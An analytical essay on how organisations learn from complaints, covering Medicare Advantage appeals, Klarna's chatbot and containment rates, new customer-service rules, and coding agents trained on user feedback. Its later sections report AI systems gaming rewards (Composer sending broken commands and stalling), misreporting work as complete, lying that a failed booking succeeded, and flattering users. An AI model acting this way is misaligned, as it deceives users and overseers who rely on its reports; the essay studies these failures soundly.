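Money is one of the main reasons patients don't appeal. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that they hesitate because they may have to pay for the longer stay if they lose. The family of Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month. At that rate, a patient who waited 11 days for a decision, as Kell did, would risk owing between $4,400 and $5,100. Quick decisions reduce this risk, and another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, got an answer the day after she received notice, before her coverage ended. Later stages are much slower, and the complaint cites a hospital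 executive who said the whole process could take up to two and a half years. Two of the patients died while their appeals were pending.

Patients recovering from a stroke or a broken hip may be too ill to gather medical records and may not know they can appeal. The complaint also alleges that employees refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, saying the reports were proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. Patients who haven't seen the prediction can't point out errors in it, such as an assumption that they live with a spouse who has in fact died.

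Help from someone who knows the system can make a large difference. After heart surgery, Darlene Buckner went home because UnitedHealth had refused to pay for rehabilitation. A case worker at the hospital appealed for her that day and won the next day. Buckner then needed another referral, so she didn't enter a rehabilitation facility until four days later.

Hospitals have a stronger motive to contest a denial when they have already provided the treatment. *Variation in medical claim denials* found that Medicare Advantage insurers eventually reversed 60.8% of all denied claims for professional services such as doctors' visits, whether or not anyone had contested them. The comparable figure for prior authorization was 9.3%. Many rejected bills probably need only a corrected code, so the gap doesn't show that patients miss thousands of good appeals. But billing departments routinely pursue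 unpaid claims, while most patients have never appealed before.

Some patients also have good reasons to accept a denial. The insurer may be right, or another treatment may do just as well. About 27% of the denials in 2024 were partial, and a patient who asked for 14 therapy sessions and got ten may try those first.

### When few appeals look like consent

The appeal rate is a poor measure of whether patients accept denials, because other differences between insurers can also affect it. In 2024 patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before they become appeals. CVS may make worse decisions, or it may have an easier appeals process. An insurer's managers could still easily mistake the 88.5% of denials that nobody appeals for decisions that patients accept.

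A high overturn rate can be ambiguous too. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at first appeals, which may help explain why they overturn more denials than insurers in markets without automatic review. An insurer that was less willing to reverse its denials would look more accurate, even if its original decisions were no better.

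Overturning denials on appeal can also cost an insurer less than improving its first decisions. Suppose it denies 1,000 requests worth $10,000 each, and a fair review would have approved 300 of them. At the 2024 rates, appeals would overturn about 93, and the insurer would save roughly $2.1 million on the other 207. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually pays or defaults when a patient reaches a federal administrative judge, so that no case reaches the Medicare Appeals Council. UnitedHealth denies this too. If it were true, each concession would correct one denial but prevent the council from reviewing the general practice, much as cancelling individual Robodebt debts left the calculation unchanged.

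Insurers also have evidence of possible errors that doesn't depend on patients appealing. According to the complaint, Frank Perry went home after several denials, fell repeatedly and returned to hospital. An insurer has records of both the denial and the later hospital bill, so it could compare how often patients return to hospital after a denial and after an approval. The two groups would differ in health, and a fall at home doesn't prove that a denial was wrong. But if readmissions rose unexpectedly among patients who never appealed, the insurer could review those patients' files first.

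Insurers object that the inspector general's figures are out of date. An industry group told MedCity News (2026) that health plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all markets, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. Dropping a requirement prevents wrongful denials without anyone having to find them, but it doesn't show whether the remaining denials are correct. The inspector general plans to review a sample of case files on care after hospital stays. If the sample includes denials that nobody appealed, the review could provide evidence of whether those denials were correct, which appeal statistics lack.

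## AI customer service at Klarna and the new rules on reaching a person

US insurers have to tell the government how many patients appeal a denial. Companies that use chatbots for customer service rarely have to report anything similar, so the public mostly knows what they choose to announce. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later.

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved issues in less than two minutes on average. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 agents. The trade publication CX Dive reported that by May 2025 the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, response times had improved by 82% since the launch, and repeat issues had fallen by 25%.

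That same month the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that quality had fallen as a result. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year and was now recruiting so that customers could always choose to speak to a person.

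People never stopped answering Klarna's customers, although many know the story as one of a company that replaced its staff with AI, regretted it and went back. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Polish for "Klarna laid off 700 employees"; Chum, 2026) still told it much like that in August 2026. The figure of 700 was Klarna's estimate of how many people's work the assistant did, not the number of people Klarna dismissed. Klarna did shrink by more than a thousand employees, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). If the assistant's 2.3 million chats in its first month were two-thirds of the total, people must have handled more than a million others. In May 2025 Klarna was still paying outside firms for a few thousand human agents.

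Klarna's return to human agents was also tiny at first. Ivanova reports that the company had two new freelance agents and a spokesperson told her "we're very much still AI-first". Apart from such freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually take over from the outsourced agents, so his plan mostly changed who would answer the chats the AI assistant did not handle. Since then Klarna has given AI more to do. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that can shop for users and take over chores (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). There seem to be no public figures for 2026 on how many service contacts Klarna's AI handles or how many customers have to get in touch again.

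### What Klarna could learn from two agents

Klarna's spokesperson said the freelancers' job combines customer service with "real-time product feedback". In most call centres, employees provide that feedback without anyone having planned it, but Klarna was now listing it as part of the work. An outsourced agent who notices a fault has to report it through a contractor before anyone at Klarna can trace it. A freelancer who works directly for Klarna might be able to report it more directly.

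Even two agents could notice a rare fault. Suppose each handles 1,000 chats a month, and a fault in the app causes one chat in every thousand. If the agents receive a random selection of chats, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of them will see the fault in a given month. They may still not recognise it, because two customers with the same problem may reach different agents three weeks apart. In practice, the selection would also not be random, since the chatbot takes the easy questions first.

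Klarna's chatbot may have passed on more of the hard cases than its critics assumed. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found it "underwhelming" because it recited the company's documents and quickly handed him to human support. He also praised it for not inventing answers. Customers might find such a bot dull, but it sends unusual problems to someone who can investigate them. This was only one person's test, and Siemiatkowski has not explained in his published remarks how Klarna noticed that quality had fallen.

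The 25% drop in repeat issues is Klarna's best evidence that its assistant solves problems, because customers with unsolved problems have a reason to come back. But repeats also fall when more of those customers give up. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 chats fail. If half of those customers try again, Klarna counts 100 repeats. If only 37.5% do, it counts 75, a 25% drop with no more problems solved. The improvement may well be real, since a chatbot that answers at once makes trying again easier, but to confirm it Klarna would need to ask some of the customers who did not return whether their problems were solved.

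### How a chat counts as contained

The containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human employee. Companies like it because each contained chat saves an employee's time and their software can count these chats automatically. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a customer who leaves after a third irrelevant answer raises the rate as much as one who leaves with the problem solved.

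In a hypothetical example, 1,250 customers start a chat. The chatbot transfers 250 of them to an employee, and the other 1,000 chats count as contained, even though 150 of those customers gave up. The company then moves the button for reaching an employee to a page that few people find, and another 100 customers give up.

| | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chats started | 1,250 | 1,250 |
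| Transferred to an employee | 250 | 150 |
| Contained | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Contained, problem solved | 850 | 850 |
| Contained, customer gave up | 150 | 250 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 88% |
| Share of all chats in which the chatbot solved the problem | 68% | 68% |

The containment rate rises by eight points, though the chatbot helps no more people than before. The 100 customers who no longer reach a person are among the most informative, because the chatbot could not handle their problems.

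To tell the 850 from the 150, the company has to look at what happens after the chat. Suppose it follows all 1,000 customers in the first column for a month and records what each one does first.

| What the customer does next | Problem solved | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts the company again within 72 hours | 43 | 45 |
| Cancels the account | 17 | 12 |
| Complains to an outside body | 0 | 3 |
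| None of these | 790 | 90 |

A repeat contact is a useful warning, because 51% of the contained chats followed by one had failed, compared with 15% of all contained chats. Cancellations are a weaker sign, because people also cancel when they move house or find a better price, and only 12 of the 29 customers who cancelled here had given up on a chat. An outside complaint almost always means that something went wrong, but there are only three. The biggest difficulty, shown in the last row, is that 90 of the 150 customers who gave up do nothing that the company can see.

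A survey could find the customers who gave up, but not reliably through a box that appears when the chat closes. If 150 of 1,000 customers gave up, and one in 25 of them fills in the box compared with one in ten satisfied customers, the company gets 91 answers, of which six report an unsolved problem. That suggests a failure rate of 7% when the true rate is 15%. Angry customers may instead be especially keen to answer, in which case the survey would overstate the failure rate. Phoning 100 randomly chosen customers a few weeks later, and trying again when they don't pick up, would cost more per answer but would measure the failure rate to within about seven percentage points.

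Waiting a few weeks matters because a customer can leave a chat satisfied with a wrong answer. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the airline's discount for bereaved travellers within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. Moffatt took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia, which rejected the argument that Air Canada was not responsible for its chatbot and ordered the airline to compensate him. His original chat would have counted as contained, and he could have given it a top rating, because the error became visible only when he asked for his money.

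Averages can also hide poor results on the contacts that matter most for finding errors. In a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, which New York City cites in support of its new rule, customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved much since then, so these are not today's rates. The gap is still plausible, because a return usually follows a fixed procedure, while a customer disputing a bill is telling the company that its records are wrong.

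### What an AI model can learn from transcripts

Companies can reply that they no longer need employees to notice failed chats, since an AI model can read all of them. It would find many. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, described in November 2026 how a shopper named Wang Shuang asked why her order had not moved after two weeks, when the seller had promised to send it within seven days. The chatbot said it understood how she felt and asked her to wait patiently. She asked for a person, got the same answer, tried again at different times of day, then gave up and requested a refund. Any competent model would mark that chat as a failure, even though she had stopped complaining.

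Suppose a model reads the 1,000 contained chats in the example and flags 120 of the 150 in which the customer gave up, along with 85 of the other 850. Of the 205 flagged chats, 59% would be real failures. The company would find far more failures this way than from repeat contacts, and could find them the same evening.

The model would have more trouble finding the reason for the failure. Wang's transcript shows that her parcel was late but not why. An employee could have called the warehouse and learned that the item was out of stock or that a label had fallen off, which might have helped every other customer waiting for the same product. A chatbot could do this too if the company let it question warehouse staff or open the stock records. A model that reads transcripts afterwards can't question a customer who has already left.

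Wrong answers that sound right are even harder to detect. The China Consumers Association published the case of a buyer named Gong, who paid a deposit on a used car after an AI agent told him that the price included the transfer and registration fees. At the dealership, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan ($148) for the transfer. The transcript would show a clear question, a clear answer and a customer who went on to buy. To find the mistake, a model would have to compare the answer with the dealership's actual fees, which works only if the dealership keeps an up-to-date record of them.

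Customers also change what they write once they learn how the system reacts. Fu Jia, a student interviewed by Huxiu, reaches employees by choosing the hotline's complaints option whatever her problem is, and by insulting chatbots or typing words about suicide. She said she did not want to act like a madwoman for a robot but could hardly find a person otherwise. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 require providers of human-like AI services to intervene when a user clearly expresses an intention of self-harm, and one way to do so is to connect the user to a person. A model that sorted her messages by topic would record a complaint or an emergency when she only wanted help with a purchase. Worse, employees may start to doubt people who really are in danger. Amazon's warehouse managers similarly corrupted the company's data by changing time records to get around its staffing software.

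Employees who still talk to customers can improve the chatbot. A customer service worker whom Huxiu calls Hu Tu writes up each complaint the AI could not handle, and her company adds it to the material the chatbot uses to answer questions. This process covers only customers persistent enough to reach a person, and it corrects the chatbot's answers, so the faulty product or bill may remain as it was. Her team has shrunk from 14 people to eight. The remaining cases are harder and the customers angrier, but the company still judges her on response time and customer ratings, so the time she spends writing up faults counts against her.

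Managers at her company also use AI to analyse the service data and write scripts for employees. An agent who must follow a script may hear about an unexpected problem but have no chance to ask about it. The company would then learn little more from that agent than from the chatbot.

To make a fair comparison, a company could take a random sample of closed chats, have a model judge from each transcript what caused the problem and whether it was solved, and then phone the customers and check the accounts. This test would be cheap to run, but there seems to be no published example. Any guess about how much transcripts miss would depend heavily on the type of contact.

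### Complaints that go to outside bodies

Some customers who can't reach an employee complain to a consumer association instead. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). Nearly 27% concerned after-sales service, the most common category. The association reported a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service and other general AI tools. People complained about wrong answers, companies not keeping promises their AI agents had made, and difficulty reaching a person.

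The total fell by 1.01% from a year earlier, or about 10,000 complaints, and the reports give no number for complaints about AI, so these figures don't show a surge in complaints that chatbots had turned away. Complaints about after-sales service also include late repairs and refused refunds, which existed long before chatbots. AI may have solved many small problems that would once have become complaints, while causing a smaller number of new ones. Testing whether complaints are moving from companies to outside bodies would require the number each company received and the number outside bodies received about it, before and after it introduced a chatbot.

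A single case can still show what information a company loses. On 23 June a smart lock failed and locked a woman named Wang and her family, including a six-month-old baby, out of their home. They tried passwords, keys and a power bank, which can revive a lock with a flat battery. The after-sales hotline offered only an AI system, and after about 50 minutes Wang paid a locksmith. An engineer at the manufacturer would want to know that all three methods failed, because that points to something other than a dead battery. The association learned of the failure because Wang complained, and the locksmith may have learned more about it by taking the lock apart.

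Unlike a company's own staff, outside bodies can see the same problem at many companies. But they can't inspect a customer's account, and they hear from few people. In the invented example above, three of the 150 customers who gave up complained to an outside body, and that number may be too high. A fault that affects 100 people might produce two such complaints, perhaps to different agencies.

### New York City's proposed rule

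On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service. In *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, Sundaram (2026) reports that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that he feared AI would make this worse. The rule would apply to any company that does business in the city, and to any system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* confirms that this includes old-fashioned phone menus.

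Businesses would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. Fu Jia described a hotline that played typing sounds while what she took to be an AI system spoke, which shows why this rule is needed. It would also become a deceptive and unconscionable practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers.

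The rule does not flatly require a human agent. Brinsa explains that if a business offers no way to reach a person, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule, and the business would have to prove otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. The normal way to comply is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated waiting time. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can instead provide one of seven alternatives:

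- the hours when employees are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a call back, with a stated time for the reply

The last of these would satisfy an anonymous New Yorker who commented on the proposal. After missing a call from a pharmacy, this person spent more than four minutes shouting at an AI phone system to leave the information the staff had asked for. The commenter would have been content with voicemail. A pharmacist who listens to a message can learn that a prescription has the wrong dose almost as well as one who answers the phone.

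Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated contacts they resolved without a transfer and how many came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count can reveal errors in the first. In the invented example, a company that wrongly reported all 1,000 contained chats as resolved would also have to report that 88 customers came back within three days, and a regulator could ask why.

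However, a three-day window is short for many errors. If a chatbot wrongly says it has cancelled a double charge, the customer may not find out until the next monthly statement. Moffatt's case would also have fallen outside the window, as would those of the 90 customers who gave up and did nothing. According to the summary on Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the required logs would record whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether a person then corrected the charge or returned the call.

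A first violation would cost $525, a second $1,050 and each later one $3,500, and the business would have to compensate the people it had harmed. The department can subpoena records and has a new research division for investigations that rely on data, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It currently must complete a formal rule before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable, which helps explain why it is writing one about chatbots. The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, two days before its public hearing.

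### California and Spain

California's governor had signed a law with much the same purpose three weeks before the city's administration called its own proposal the first of its kind in the country. From 1 January 2027, companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue will have to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). Otherwise they can schedule a conversation within one business day. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A reader commented there that companies would book a call for the next day and then say the customer had not picked up.

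Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, from December 2025, sets stricter targets for speed. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity, water and telecommunications, and gives them until late December 2026 to adapt. They may not make an answering machine or similar system the only way to get service. When customers phone and ask for a person, the company must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. It must also resolve complaints within 15 working days.

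The Spanish targets are easier to check than New York's ban on "unreasonably" sending people in circles, because phone systems record waiting times automatically. But a company can meet a three-minute target with agents who know very little, as Australia's benefits service showed when it hired temporary staff for Robodebt inquiries. New York's count of repeat contacts would better show whether the answers were useful. A rule that combined both measures would be harder to satisfy with bad service.

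### What businesses can object

The most obvious objection is the cost of human agents. An engineer who builds customer service chatbots in China told Huxiu that many of her clients receive most of their questions at night, when no employees are working, and that the questions are mostly trivial and repetitive. Another worker in the industry estimated that a chatbot might cost a few per cent as much as human agents. Customers benefit if the saving lowers prices, and most people would rather learn a shop's opening hours from a chatbot at midnight than from a person the next morning.

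Making it easy to reach a person may also fill the queue with customers the chatbot could have helped. In the example of 1,250 chats, suppose the 150 customers who would have given up now press 0, and so do 300 of the 850 whom the chatbot would have helped. Employees would then receive 700 contacts instead of 250, and somebody with a serious billing error would wait behind people asking how to reset a password. New York's alternatives reduce this problem, since a business with a long queue can offer a contact form or a call back. A good chatbot also reduces it, because customers who expect a quick and correct answer have little reason to press 0.

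Small businesses have a stronger complaint, because California's law exempts them but New York's would apply to any company doing business in the city. A shop with a phone menu and one employee could comply with the rule on reaching a person by giving an email address, but counting contacts and repeat users every year might take more effort than the service itself. The ban on wrong answers might also lead a cautious company to replace a capable chatbot with one that only quotes documents, or to stop offering help by chat.

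The two people in the Chinese industry said that connecting customers to employees is not technically difficult, and that companies that leave out the connection do so by choice. Ready-made products can already offer a button, recognise a request for a person, or detect that several exchanges have failed to solve the problem.

### Whether a company has to learn from what customers say

Under any of these rules, a company could keep correcting the same error for one customer after another without fixing its cause. Brinsa warns that a customer may get past the chatbot only to reach an employee who can't reverse a charge or contact anyone who can. Even an employee who can reverse it may refund that one customer and close the case. The law would then have restored human contact but not the rest of the process by which complaints lead a company to fix its errors.

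A company has its own reasons to repair faults that cost it money, so the law may not need to go further for those. If a billing error gives customers free months, someone in the finance department will probably look for the cause. But a company can profit from an error that overcharges customers. Suppose it takes an extra $12 from each of 4,000 customers, and 5% of them notice and complain. The company refunds those 200 people promptly and politely, at a cost of $2,400, and keeps the other $45,600. Its service figures would look excellent, and it would lose money by searching for the cause.

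A legal duty to learn from complaints would be difficult to enforce. Regulators can measure how long a customer waits, but they would have to judge whether a manager took a complaint seriously, and a company could easily produce records of meetings that led to no changes. A more practical rule would require a company to record the cause whenever it refunds a charge, and to search its accounts for other customers with the same error once a certain number have complained.

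A provision in New York's proposal could have a similar effect, because it would require violators to compensate the people they had harmed. If the city applied it only to people who had complained, the company in the example would still gain from not looking for the fault. If the city required repayment to everyone the fault affected, the company would owe the whole $48,000 as well as the fines, and would have a reason to find the fault after the first few calls.

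## Coding agents and chatbots that learn from their users' corrections

Programmers who use an AI coding tool report its mistakes just by working. They don't have to complain and rely on somebody to pass the complaint on, as a customer disputing a wrong charge does. When the tool suggests a line of code, they accept it, ignore it, change it or tell the tool to stop, and the software records their response. Some companies train their models on these responses, so a correction can change a model within hours without any employee reading it.

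### How a keypress becomes a reward

Cursor is a code editor that predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model that makes these suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. They train the model by reinforcement learning, which gives each of its actions a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward actions more likely.

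In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

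The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions and collecting new reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

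The training mostly removed bad suggestions, as Cursor intended, but Cursor gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. A withheld suggestion receives a reward of 0 whether or not the programmer would have welcomed it. The model acts partly at random, which reduces this problem because some doubtful suggestions still appear.

Acceptance also comes too early to reveal many mistakes. A programmer may accept a line that looks right and find the bug a week later, after the model has received its reward of 0.75. For Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, Cursor uses slower signals, such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user's next message shows dissatisfaction. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after this training, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied messages 3.13%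 less often.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad feedback. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model began sending broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor was monitoring how often the model edited code, so it noticed the second behavior and changed the reward. Both behaviors resemble those of Christiano's imagined law enforcement, which lowered the number of complaints by suppressing them.

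Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempt by a model to trick them works like a bug report. This holds for tricks that annoy users or change a metric someone monitors. But a model that learned to write code that looks right and fails months later might still earn high rewards.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between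 one user message and the next.

These figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by February, when Anthropic published the figures, a user had to average about five a day, and people who found the agent useless had probably left. The experienced group therefore consists of enthusiasts, who may also give the agent harder tasks. Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so its model Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause.

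In about 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If these shares are the same for all users, interruptions to supply context or corrections rise from about 1.6 to 2.9 per hundred turns as people gain experience.

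The company usually learns more from such an interruption than from an approval. A user who stops the agent to say that it is editing the wrong file has identified the error. Somebody who clicks "yes" forty times in an hour soon stops reading, but an approval at least shows that the action appeared in front of a person. If an agent runs for 40 minutes without an interruption, the user may have watched every step or left the desk. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet screen attentively for only half an hour.

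Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require approval of every action, and says users should instead be able to step in when it matters. The company sells the agent and benefits from long, unattended runs, but its argument is reasonable. Among its own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer corrections can mean fewer mistakes, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

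Interruptions are only a small part of the feedback users give coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, but in about 46% they let it finish and objected in their next message. A company that counted only interruptions would miss nine in ten objections.

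In the same data, users saved only 59% of the agents' code to their projects. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, which Baumann and colleagues say could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the code saved in those sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote everything themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but if a company rewards its model when users keep its code, it could be rewarding code they didn't read.

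### The failures that nobody mentions

Chatbot users often say nothing when an answer is wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found them in 63%. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed.

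Many of those users had little opportunity to object, since 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user. In longer conversations, the share of unmentioned failures was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer a sample of the old questions and found far fewer failures, though most were still invisible. But no users replied to the new answers, so we don't know how people would have reacted.

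Skilled users give much more feedback. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), the most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations and the least skilled in 24%, partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. They also reacted very differently:

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| With a failure | 64 | 24 |
| User clearly showed it | 38 | 3 |
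| User gave no sign | 14 | 21 |
| Mixed signs | 12 | Under 1 |

A company that relied on complaints would receive about thirteen times as many from skilled users as from beginners, and might conclude that beginners were doing well. The method accounts for part of this difference, because the model that rated users' skill counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill. Still, the difference suggests that interruptions by experienced Claude Code users are good evidence of the errors those users encounter, but weak evidence of the errors other users encounter.

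Chat logs can also be unclear about what happened after a user objected. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 coding sessions in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. Only 9% of the episodes ended in a resolution visible in the log, and 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. The study included only problems that users had objected to, which makes the second figure less surprising. If a programmer rewrote or discarded the code without comment, the chat didn't record the error. In 23% of the episodes the agent had misreported its own work, for example by declaring success too early, and a user who believed the report would have had no reason to object.

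### What a revert detects when fewer people review the code

Programmers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. If the change later causes problems, someone can undo it with another change, called a revert. Reverts are easy to count, so companies use them as a rough measure of quality.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly.

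Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

A revert happens when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Less thorough review may let more faults through, which would increase reverts. But review also teaches colleagues how the code works, so with less of it, fewer people may be able to recognise or trace a fault, which would reduce reverts. Developers also have less reason to undo a whole change if an AI agent can fix the fault in ten minutes.

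In this invented example, these effects cancel out:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| With a serious fault | 100 | 200 |
| Faults that review catches | 40 | 50 |
| Faults that reach the product | 60 | 150 |
| Faults that lead to a revert | 15 | 30 |
| Reverts per 100 pull requests | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The revert rate would stay the same even though two and a half times as many faults reached the product. The study doesn't show that this happened. The steady rate would be good news if the automated reviewers caught everything that people used to catch.

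He and his colleagues also found that developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they opened new features 4.8 points more often too, so they may just have been busier. The researchers estimate that by April 2026 the number of bug fixes per developer had grown about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that their measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Experienced engineers could test for this by reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen changes from before and after the order, without knowing which were which.

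The company was an enthusiastic adopter, but code review is also declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for changes made without it. Longer code may explain some of the decline, and people still reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

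### When a thumbs-up outweighed the testers

Chatbot companies can also train on ratings. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes the user one click and costs the company almost nothing to collect, but it shows only whether the user liked the answer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one, the tool the model used to book tickets failed. Users could not see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who rewarded this. Even when only 2% of users did so, it learned to recognise them and gave the others appropriate advice.

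Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not get worse. Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could have made the model look safer than it was. The researchers chose situations because they expected problems there, and they used other language models to play the users. The experiments therefore show that training on ratings can teach deception, but they do not measure how often this happens.

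On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI thought the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations might also have contributed, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

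Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had just taught the model to get good ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well. The automated tests came from a different source, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.

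The testers' warning was not very clear either. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine, so this case alone can't show that a hunch should outweigh good test results. But a hunch can be a reason to investigate. Before the release, OpenAI could have asked the testers which answers had bothered them, looked for what those answers had in common, and written a test for it.

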